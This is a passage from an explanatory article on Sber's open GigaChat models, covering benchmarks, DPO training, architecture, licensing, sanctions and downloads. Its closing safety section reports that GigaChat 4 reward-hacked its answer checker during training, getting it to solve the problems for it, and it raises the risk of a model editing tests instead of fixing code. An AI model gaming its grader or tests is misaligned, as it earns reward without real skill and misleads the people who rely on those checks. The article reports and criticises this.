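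Sber's selection of results favored the new model. Its table gave the new model's score on MERA's separate programming benchmark, 0.338, but left the older model's entry blank, although MERA's *GigaChat 2 Max* (2025) publicly records that score as 0.346. In the card for 3.1 Ultra, ai-sage later added more results where the preview trailed GigaChat 2 MAX, including the MMLU exam questions in English (0.843 against 0.860) and Russian (0.791 against 0.800). These gaps are small, but they make the preview a modest and uneven improvement on the model it was meant to succeed.

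Sber also claimed that the preview outperformed DeepSeek V3.1 in Russian. The later card has figures only for the older DeepSeek V3-0324, which the preview narrowly beat on MERA, by 0.683 to 0.677, but lost to on the Russian MMLU questions and on RUBQ. The claim to first place on MERA no longer holds. ai-sage's leaderboard entry for 3.1 Ultra ranks 22nd, even though its score of 0.712 is higher than the preview's. These MERA scores all come from the old version of the benchmark; a new one with 12 private tests followed in September 2026, according to MERA's *Find a benchmark*.

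For Lightning, Sber claimed the quality of Qwen3-4B, Alibaba's dense model with 4 billion parameters. The repository compares it with the updated version of July 2025:

| Test | GigaChat 3 Lightning | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions, Russian) | 0.683 | 0.597 |
| RUBQ (Russian factual questions) | 0.652 | 0.317 |
| MMLU (exam questions, English) | 0.740 | 0.708 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 0.606 | 0.685 |
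| BBH (varied reasoning problems) | 0.453 | 0.717 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 0.273 | 0.375 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.350 | 0.537 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 0.700 | 0.888 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | 0.203 | 0.305 |
| HumanEval+ (writing short programs) | 0.695 | 0.878 |

Lightning wins three of the ten tests, all on knowledge. It gives twice as many correct answers on RUBQ, which is an advantage for a Russian assistant. It loses all the tests of reasoning, mathematics and programming, most by a wide margin. Even Qwen3-1.7B does better in mathematics, scoring 0.752. The claim of equal quality holds only for users who mainly need factual knowledge, especially in Russian.

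### What the release of 3.1 revealed

The November tables contained no chat comparisons. These appeared in March 2026, when ai-sage published 3.1 Ultra with results from four tests of open-ended answers:

| Test | Ultra Preview | GigaChat 2 MAX | DeepSeek V3-0324 | 3.1 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena Hard Logs V3 | 50.5 | 64.9 | 80.1 | 90.2 |
| Validator SBS Pollux | 40.1 | 54.4 | 74.5 | 83.3 |
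| RU LLM Arena | 44.9 | 55.4 | 72.1 | 70.9 |
| Arena Hard RU | 39.0 | 61.7 | 70.7 | 82.1 |
| Average | 43.6 | 59.1 | 74.4 | 81.6 |

The preview had scored lower than its predecessor on all four tests, by 15 points on average. A user who downloaded it in November because of its exam scores got a model that was worse at conversation than the one Sber was already selling. Lightning also scored lower than its predecessor, averaging 19.3 on two of these tests against 28.1 for GigaChat 2 Lite. 3.1 Lightning raised that average to 51.2. The first Qwen3-4B scored 23.8 and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 scored 58.8, so Sber's original claim that Lightning matched Qwen3-4B in dialogue was true, at best, of the first version.

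On tests with fixed answers, 3.1 Ultra improved less. Over the ten tests for which all four models have scores, GigaChat 2 MAX averages 0.597, the preview 0.620, 3.1 Ultra 0.684 and DeepSeek V3-0324 0.666. (The averages on the card are based partly on different sets of tests.) 3.1 Ultra thus overtook DeepSeek V3-0324, which was a year old by then. Most of its progress came in mathematics. Its score on AIME, an American competition for school students, rose from 0.133 to 0.333. Its score on the English MMLU questions did not change.

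The model card for 3.1 Lightning gives an average of 0.631 over seven tests, ahead of Qwen3-4B's 0.612. The 0.631 looks like a typing error, because the seven scores average 0.613, which reduces the lead to about 0.001. The seven tests also no longer include MATH-500, GPQA or LiveCodeBench, three on which the original Lightning trailed Qwen.

### What Sber changed in the training

The main addition was a full DPO stage, which the preview had lacked. The team had already used a modified DPO on the first open model in early 2025, but adapting it to the larger models took several changes.

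The team ran DPO in native FP8. Developers usually train in a finer format and round the weights to FP8 afterwards, which can reduce accuracy because the model wasn't trained with rounded numbers. When the training calculations use FP8, the model adjusts to the rounding as it learns. FP8's smaller size matters especially for DPO, which compares the model with a reference copy. Two copies of Ultra take 2,808 gigabytes in BF16 and 1,404 in FP8, not counting anything else training needs. ai-sage report that native FP8 recovered the quality that rounding afterwards can lose, and in some cases beat BF16, but the card gives no figures.

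The preference pairs came from the preview's own behavior, so DPO trained the model to avoid its own mistakes. If other models had written the bad answers, much of the training would have targeted mistakes that GigaChat seldom makes.

One such mistake was the repetitive loop, in which a model writes the same phrase repeatedly. Each repetition makes the next more probable, because the model tends to continue the pattern in the preceding text. The team developed its own metric to detect loops, according to *Sber has released two open-source MoE models*, a post on Telegram. It also tuned the batch size and the weight of the DPO term, and applied a factor that decays over long sequences, presumably so that the late tokens of a long answer count for less. The model cards do not include figures for how often the models looped before and after these changes.

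The team also trained the MTP layer during DPO. DPO changes which tokens the main model is likely to produce, so an MTP layer that wasn't updated would keep drafting the old ones. The main model would then reject more drafts, and generation would be slower.

DPO accounts for only part of the improvement in scores. Between pre-training and instruction training, the team added more material on mathematics, the sciences, medicine and finance, which probably explains the progress in mathematics. It also used other models to check the training dialogues, and rewrote its guidelines on style and formatting. The style rules may have helped in the chat tests, since judges often favor well-formatted answers. For Lightning, the Russian MMLU score stayed at 0.68 while the chat average more than doubled, so the model's answers were much better presented, with no gain in knowledge.

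### Harmlessness and political questions

On ruHHH, MERA's test of recognizing honest, helpful and harmless answers, 3.1 Ultra scored 0.820, 0.864 and 0.931 respectively. It got one more answer right than GigaChat 2 MAX on honesty, two more on helpfulness and one fewer on harmlessness, so there is no measurable difference between the two models on this test.

*iva's shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, reports a small independent test of political bias in Ultra Preview. The test used 21 questions that are sensitive in Russia, such as who started the war in Ukraine. Anthropic's model Claude wrote the questions and assessed the answers. In English the preview refused two questions and showed no pro-Russian bias, while in Russian it refused three and gave three biased answers. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, tested on questions sensitive in China, gave 19 answers biased towards the Chinese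 Communist Party in each language. With so few questions and a single AI judge, the test can show that GigaChat is far less partisan than Qwen, but not how biased GigaChat is.

Sber also gives 3.1 Ultra standing instructions through its chat template, the text that a program wraps around a conversation before passing it to the model. ai-sage included the template in the MERA entry. The template opens with a message that takes priority over anything the operator or the user writes. The message identifies the model as GigaChat, created by Sber in Russia, and requires it to answer safely and in accordance with Russian law. Because that law restricts what people may say about the war in Ukraine, the message could affect answers to questions like iva's. Anyone who runs the weights can edit or delete the message, but whatever the model learned about such subjects in training will remain.

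## Licenses, reception and Sber's reasons, up to GigaChat 4

Sber published GigaChat 3.5 Ultra in July 2026. It has 432 billion parameters, 38% fewer than 3.1 Ultra, the model it replaced, and uses 28 billion of them for each token. In FP8 the weights take about 434 gigabytes, so they fit on one server with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs, while the weights of 3.1 Ultra need two such servers.

The main change is in the attention layers. MLA had made the KV cache smaller, but the cache still grew with every token. In 3.5, some layers keep MLA and the others use GatedDeltaNet, a form of linear attention that stores no list of earlier tokens. In the standard version of GatedDeltaNet, each attention head has a matrix of fixed size, *S*, which it updates with the key *k* and value *v* of each new token:

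$$S_t = \alpha_t\, S_{t-1}\,(I - \beta_t\, k_t k_t^{\top}) + \beta_t\, v_t k_t^{\top}, \qquad \text{output}_t = S_t\, q_t$$

The factor α, between 0 and 1, lets old content fade. The bracket erases part of what the matrix stored under this key, and the last term writes the new value in its place. The matrix stays the same size however long the text is, but it cannot hold every detail of a long document, so the model also keeps some ordinary attention layers. According to the model card, *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*, the new model needs about a quarter as much KV cache per token as 3.1. If all 64 layers of 3.1 kept a cache of the same size, that would mean about 16 layers of 3.5 still keep one.

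Sber also added online reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers during training, a grader scores them, and high-scoring answers become more likely. The team credits this stage with the gains in following instructions and chat tests. The average score over fifteen tests rose from 46.2 for 3.1 Ultra to 60.1, just below the 61.0 of DeepSeek V3.2, a larger model. On MERA, which Sber had used to advertise GigaChat 3, the score fell from 71.2 to 67.3.

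The announcement, *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra Publicly Released*, reports that the model had a 68.7% win rate against OpenAI's GPT-5, as judged by another language model. This matches the average of the four chat tests on the model card. DeepSeek V3.2 averages 68.1% against GPT-5 on the same tests, so the figure is better evidence that GigaChat had caught up with DeepSeek in chat than that it had overtaken OpenAI.

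GigaChat 3.5 Reasoning followed on 10 September, adding the lengthy reasoning that the first open models lacked. Sber presented it as the only Russian open model of this kind, according to Vedomosti's *«Сбер» выпустил первую в России открытую модель ИИ с режимом рассуждений* (2026).

GigaChat 4, released on 26 November, combines quick answers and reasoning in one set of weights. It has 708 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active, and accepts about a million tokens, four times as many as 3.5. Antipov reports that Sber raised its planned pre-training from about 11 trillion tokens to 20 trillion. Of the 64 attention layers, 48 use GatedDeltaNet and the other 16 use DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which compares each new token with only the most relevant earlier passages.

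The largest gains are in programming and in agent work, where a model uses tools over many steps:

| Test | 3.1 Ultra | 3.5 Ultra, July card | 3.5 Ultra, GigaChat 4 report | GigaChat 4 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 8.6 | 42.6 | 64.7 | 80.9 | – |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 9.0 | 13.5 | 30.3 | 71.3 | 61.8 |
| DeepSWE (long programming tasks) | – | – | – | 35.4 | 74.3 |
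| HLE (very hard academic questions) | – | – | – | 23.9 | 43.4 |

Sber's two sets of figures for 3.5 Ultra differ widely. The July tests used an agent program with a limit of 250 steps, and the later ones may have used a different program or the reasoning version. On SWE-bench Verified, GigaChat 4 scores 38 points higher than 3.5 Ultra's July figure and 16 points higher than its later one. The later figure is the fairer comparison because it comes from the same technical report as GigaChat 4's score.

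Faisal notes that GigaChat 4 scores almost the same on SWE-bench Verified with reasoning (80.89) as without it (80.82). On DeepSWE, however, its score is less than half of DeepSeek's. SWE-bench Verified consists of bug fixes from public projects, which may have been in models' training data, and most of its tasks are fairly short. DeepSWE is therefore probably the better guide for a company that wants an agent for long programming jobs. GigaChat 4's clearest lead is in Russian conversation, where it scored 86 points against 82 for Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, according to Sber's press release, which the Pskov news agency PAI published as *Сбер представил GigaChat 4* (2026).

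### What Sber published under which license

Sber has published more with each flagship. GigaChat 3 Ultra Preview came without a base version, while 3.5 Ultra and GigaChat 4 came with base models and training checkpoints. Sber also offers most models in several number formats, beginning with ai-sage's *GigaChat-20B-A3B-instruct int8*, an 8-bit copy of the first instruct model. GGUF in the table is the file format llama.cpp uses.

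| Release | License | What Sber published |
|---|---|---|
| GigaChat-20B-A3B | MIT | Base and instruct models; instruct also in BF16, int8 and GGUF |
| GigaChat-20B-A3B-instruct 1.5 | MIT | Instruct model, including BF16 |
| GigaChat 3 Ultra Preview | MIT | Instruct model in FP8 and BF16 |
| GigaChat 3 Lightning | MIT | Base model; instruct model in FP8, BF16 and GGUF |
| GigaChat 3.1 Ultra | MIT | Instruct model in FP8 and BF16 |
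| GigaChat 3.1 Lightning | MIT | Instruct model in FP8, BF16 and GGUF |
| GigaChat 3.5 Ultra | MIT | Base model; instruct model in FP8, BF16 and GGUF; training checkpoints |
| GigaChat 3.1 Audio | MIT | Model weights |
| GigaChat 3.5 Reasoning | MIT | Model weights |
| GigaChat 3.5 Omni | MIT | Model weights |
| GigaChat 4 | MIT | Base model; finished model in FP8, BF16 and GGUF; training checkpoints |
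| GigaChat 4 37B | Noncommercial, for individuals | Model weights |

The last row differs from the others. Computerra's *«Сбер» представил две модели GigaChat 4* (2026) reports that individuals may use GigaChat 4 37B for noncommercial purposes, while businesses get access through Evolution Foundation Models, a cloud platform. A company can therefore use the model on someone else's servers, but the public license does not let it run the downloaded weights itself.

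The public license does not fit well with how Sber promotes the model. In an advertisement on a Nizhny Novgorod news site, *Сбер выпустил самую быструю и эффективную модель линейки GigaChat* (2026), Sber recommends running the 37B inside a company's own network because it needs only one or two professional graphics cards. It also suggests using the model for customer support, data extraction, research and university courses. Under the public license, a company would need a separate agreement for any of the business uses, and a university would have to find out whether its staff count as individuals.

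In the advertisement, Sber gives no reason for the restriction, but a commercial one is easy to see. The flagship needs sixteen H100 GPUs in Sber's example, so few companies will run it themselves, and Sber loses little business by allowing free commercial use. The 37B runs on a single H100, and in reasoning mode it averages 81.1 over fourteen tests, against 77.2 for GigaChat 3.5, which is more than eleven times as large. Many companies that now pay for access could run it themselves instead. Those that want a small GigaChat under the MIT license still have 3.1 Lightning, an older and much weaker model.

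### The reasons Sber gives

Sber's first stated reason for releasing the models, given by the team in *GigaChat Family* in 2025, was to widen research on language processing and support industrial products for Russian. With the weights, researchers can study the model's experts or test its knowledge of Russian, and companies can fine-tune it without paying Sber. Research into how training data shape a Russian model is harder, because Sber keeps the data private. The checkpoints it has published since July 2026 only partly make up for this, because they do not show which texts produced an ability.

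When Sber launched GigaChat 3 in November 2025, it put more emphasis on companies with closed networks, which could run and fine-tune the model offline. ai-sage has since recommended 3.1 Ultra for clusters and on-premise use on the model's card, and Sber mentions deployment inside a company's own network in its press release for GigaChat 4. Open weights satisfy this reason more directly than any of Sber's others, because a bank or hospital can disconnect the server from the internet and its documents never reach Sber. The obstacle is the hardware. GigaChat 3.5 Ultra reduced the requirement from two servers to one, but GigaChat 4 raised it back to two.

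In October 2026, Anton Frolov, the Sberbank senior vice president in charge of generative AI, told Vesti, the news site of Russia's state broadcaster, that Sber considers transparency a very important principle and that all its flagship models are openly available. *В Сбербанке оценили влияние политики открытости при создании ИИ-моделей* (Feshchuk, 2026) quotes him as saying that any engineer can study the architecture and make sure that "this is a fully Russian model".

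The claim about the flagships is true only from GigaChat 3 onwards. Sber never made GigaChat 2 MAX, its flagship for most of 2025, available for download. Engineers can also verify less than Frolov suggests. They can see the full architecture in the files and compare the weights with DeepSeek's, which could support Sber's claim to have trained the model from scratch.

Such a comparison could not show that the model is "fully Russian", since other models generated much of the training text and Sber has not named them. Much of the design is also openly foreign. Researchers at MIT and Nvidia developed GatedDeltaNet, and the sparse attention in GigaChat 4 comes from DeepSeek. AI laboratories routinely borrow each other's published methods, but this means the model is "Russian" only in the sense that a Russian team designed this combination and trained the weights.

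Frolov's other stated reason was that open source is an important tool for influencing the foundations of AI throughout the world. He compared the difficulty of building such a model to that of a nuclear or space program, and said that few countries can afford it. This makes the releases partly a matter of national prestige for Sber, a state-controlled bank.

Outside commentators also see an international aim. *Russia's Sber Open-Sources 702B Parameter Model Under MIT License*, a short article about GigaChat 3, describes the license as a way to win users and contributors abroad despite sanctions. Faisal points out that laboratories beyond the reach of US sanctions can now use GigaChat 4 commercially without negotiating a license. Neither cites evidence from inside Sber. The commercial motive is better supported, because Sber's launch texts for GigaChat 4 and the 37B offer free weights and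 also direct businesses to the cloud platform. Free weights can advertise that service, and the 37B license suggests that Sber stops giving weights away when they might replace the service.

### Downloads, likes and complaints

The large models have had few users on Hugging Face, which limits their influence abroad. The site shows how many times people or programs downloaded a model in the previous month and how many registered users liked it.

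| Model | Date of count | Downloads in a month | Likes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GigaChat 3 Ultra Preview, FP8 | 19 March 2026 | 595 | 85 |
| GigaChat 3 Lightning, FP8 | 19 March 2026 | about 4,030 | 60 |
| GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, FP8 | 24 August 2026 | 552 | 71 |
| GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, GGUF | 24 August 2026 | about 1,130 | 31 |
| GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, base | 24 August 2026 | 180 | 21 |
| GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, checkpoints | 24 August 2026 | 8 | 6 |
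| GigaChat 3.1 Audio | 31 July 2026 | about 119,000 | 45 |

In March, ai-sage's Lightning had almost seven times as many downloads as Ultra Preview but fewer likes. Counting all formats, it had about eleven times as many downloads. The larger Ultra Preview attracted more attention but fewer users, as one would expect from its greater hardware requirements.

Monthly downloads of the FP8 version of 3.5 Ultra fell from 1,308 on 28 July, three weeks after release, to 552 on 24 August. The model's unusual design may have put some people off. At first, the standard versions of SGLang and vLLM, the two main programs for serving large models, could not run it, so Sber told users to install proposed code changes that the maintainers had not yet accepted.

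The audio model, which adds speech understanding to 3.1 Lightning, is the exception. Mixpeek's *GigaChat3.1-Audio-10B-A1.8B* lists it with some 119,000 downloads a month. That is over 2,600 downloads for every like, compared with about eight for 3.5 Ultra in FP8. Hugging Face counts requests for files, so one automated system that fetches the model every time it starts can add thousands. The downloads mean somebody was using the model heavily, but it may not have been many people. The count can also understate use, because a company that downloads a model once and copies it to a hundred servers counts once.

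The first open GigaChat had a modest reception, with 25 likes in mid-January 2025, a month after its release, and 33 in early March. On ai-sage's discussion page for the instruct model, the user Ainonake complained within weeks of the release that it "almost immediately starts repeating itself". This is only one user's report, but Sber later put considerable effort into reducing repetitive loops when it trained 3.1.

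A post on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own computers, announced the 3.1 models. *New Open-Weight Models Released*, a summary of that post, called them a "meaningful expansion" of the choice for local use but included no test results. Press coverage has also often relied heavily on Sber. IT Brief UK relayed the company's internal test results for 3.5 Ultra, and CNews' *Сбербанк представил GigaChat 4* (2026) opens with the same sentence as the Pskov agency's article because both outlets printed the press release.

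One developer compressed 3.5 Ultra to NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit number format, which roughly halves the memory that the FP8 weights need. The developer explains in *GigaChat3.5 432B A28B NVFP4* that compressing the router was especially risky, because rounding can slightly change its scores. A token may then go to the wrong experts, lowering quality without any error message. The developer therefore left the router, the shared expert and several other parts uncompressed. The open license made this work possible without Sber's approval or help.

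### What sanctions mean for users and for Hugging Face

The US Treasury placed Sberbank under full blocking sanctions in April 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Blocking sanctions freeze a company's property within US jurisdiction and generally forbid Americans to deal with it, which includes supplying it with funds, goods or services or receiving them from it. The sanctions also apply to firms at least half owned by blocked companies, so renaming a subsidiary does not exempt it.

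An American company therefore cannot legally pay Sber for API access without a Treasury license. It is less clear whether downloading the free weights is legal. The user pays nothing and signs no contract, and US sanctions law exempts "informational materials", which might include published weights. But a lawyer could argue that the user receives something of value from a blocked company. The MIT license does not help, because it waives only Sber's own rights and does not override US sanctions. Faisal advises anyone in the United States to check the rules before downloading or using GigaChat 4.

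Hugging Face, an American company, has a different problem. It stores hundreds of gigabytes for Sber's team and lets anyone download them, which looks more like a continuing service to Sber than a single download does. The models were still on the site in late November 2026. If Hugging Face removed them, existing copies would keep working and the license would still allow others to host them elsewhere. But Sber would lose its main channel to foreign developers, and new users would have to trust copies from third parties.

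### Safety testing

Sber has published far more about its models' abilities than about their safety. For the first open models and for 3.1 Ultra, there are results from MERA's ruHHH test. The card for 3.5 Ultra gives scores from 20 tests of the base model and 15 of the instruct model, none of which measures safety. There are no figures for how often the model refuses harmful requests, how easily users can talk it out of refusing, or whether it could help with cyberattacks or weapons. The results that Antipov and Faisal cite from the GigaChat 4 technical report also all measure ability.

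These gaps matter more for the recent releases. Sber says that GigaChat 4 can work unattended for hours and take more than a hundred steps, with access to files, code and outside services. Errors or harmful instructions can do more damage in such work than in a chat. Since July 2026 Sber has also published the base versions of its flagships, which have not had the later training that teaches a model to refuse. The API's content filter does not apply to downloaded copies of any of the models.

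The most interesting safety finding is in Sber's press release for GigaChat 4, which lists it among the model's achievements. During training, the model "hacked" the system that checked its answers, so that the checker stopped grading and began solving the mathematics problems for it. Researchers call this reward hacking. The training rewards whatever the checker accepts, so a model that can manipulate the checker can earn the reward without learning the mathematics. The checker was probably a language model, since it could solve the problems, and GigaChat may have manipulated it through the text of its answers.

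Sber lists this hack beside a browser-based operating system and a port of a Mario game, as an example of the model going beyond expected scenarios. It does not say there how often the hack occurred, how the team stopped it, or whether the finished model still takes such shortcuts. A company that lets GigaChat 4 write code and run its own tests would need to know, because a model that does might change the tests instead of fixing the code. Outside researchers can look for the behavior in the published checkpoints, but these come from the base model's pre-training, and the hack most likely arose in the later reinforcement learning.
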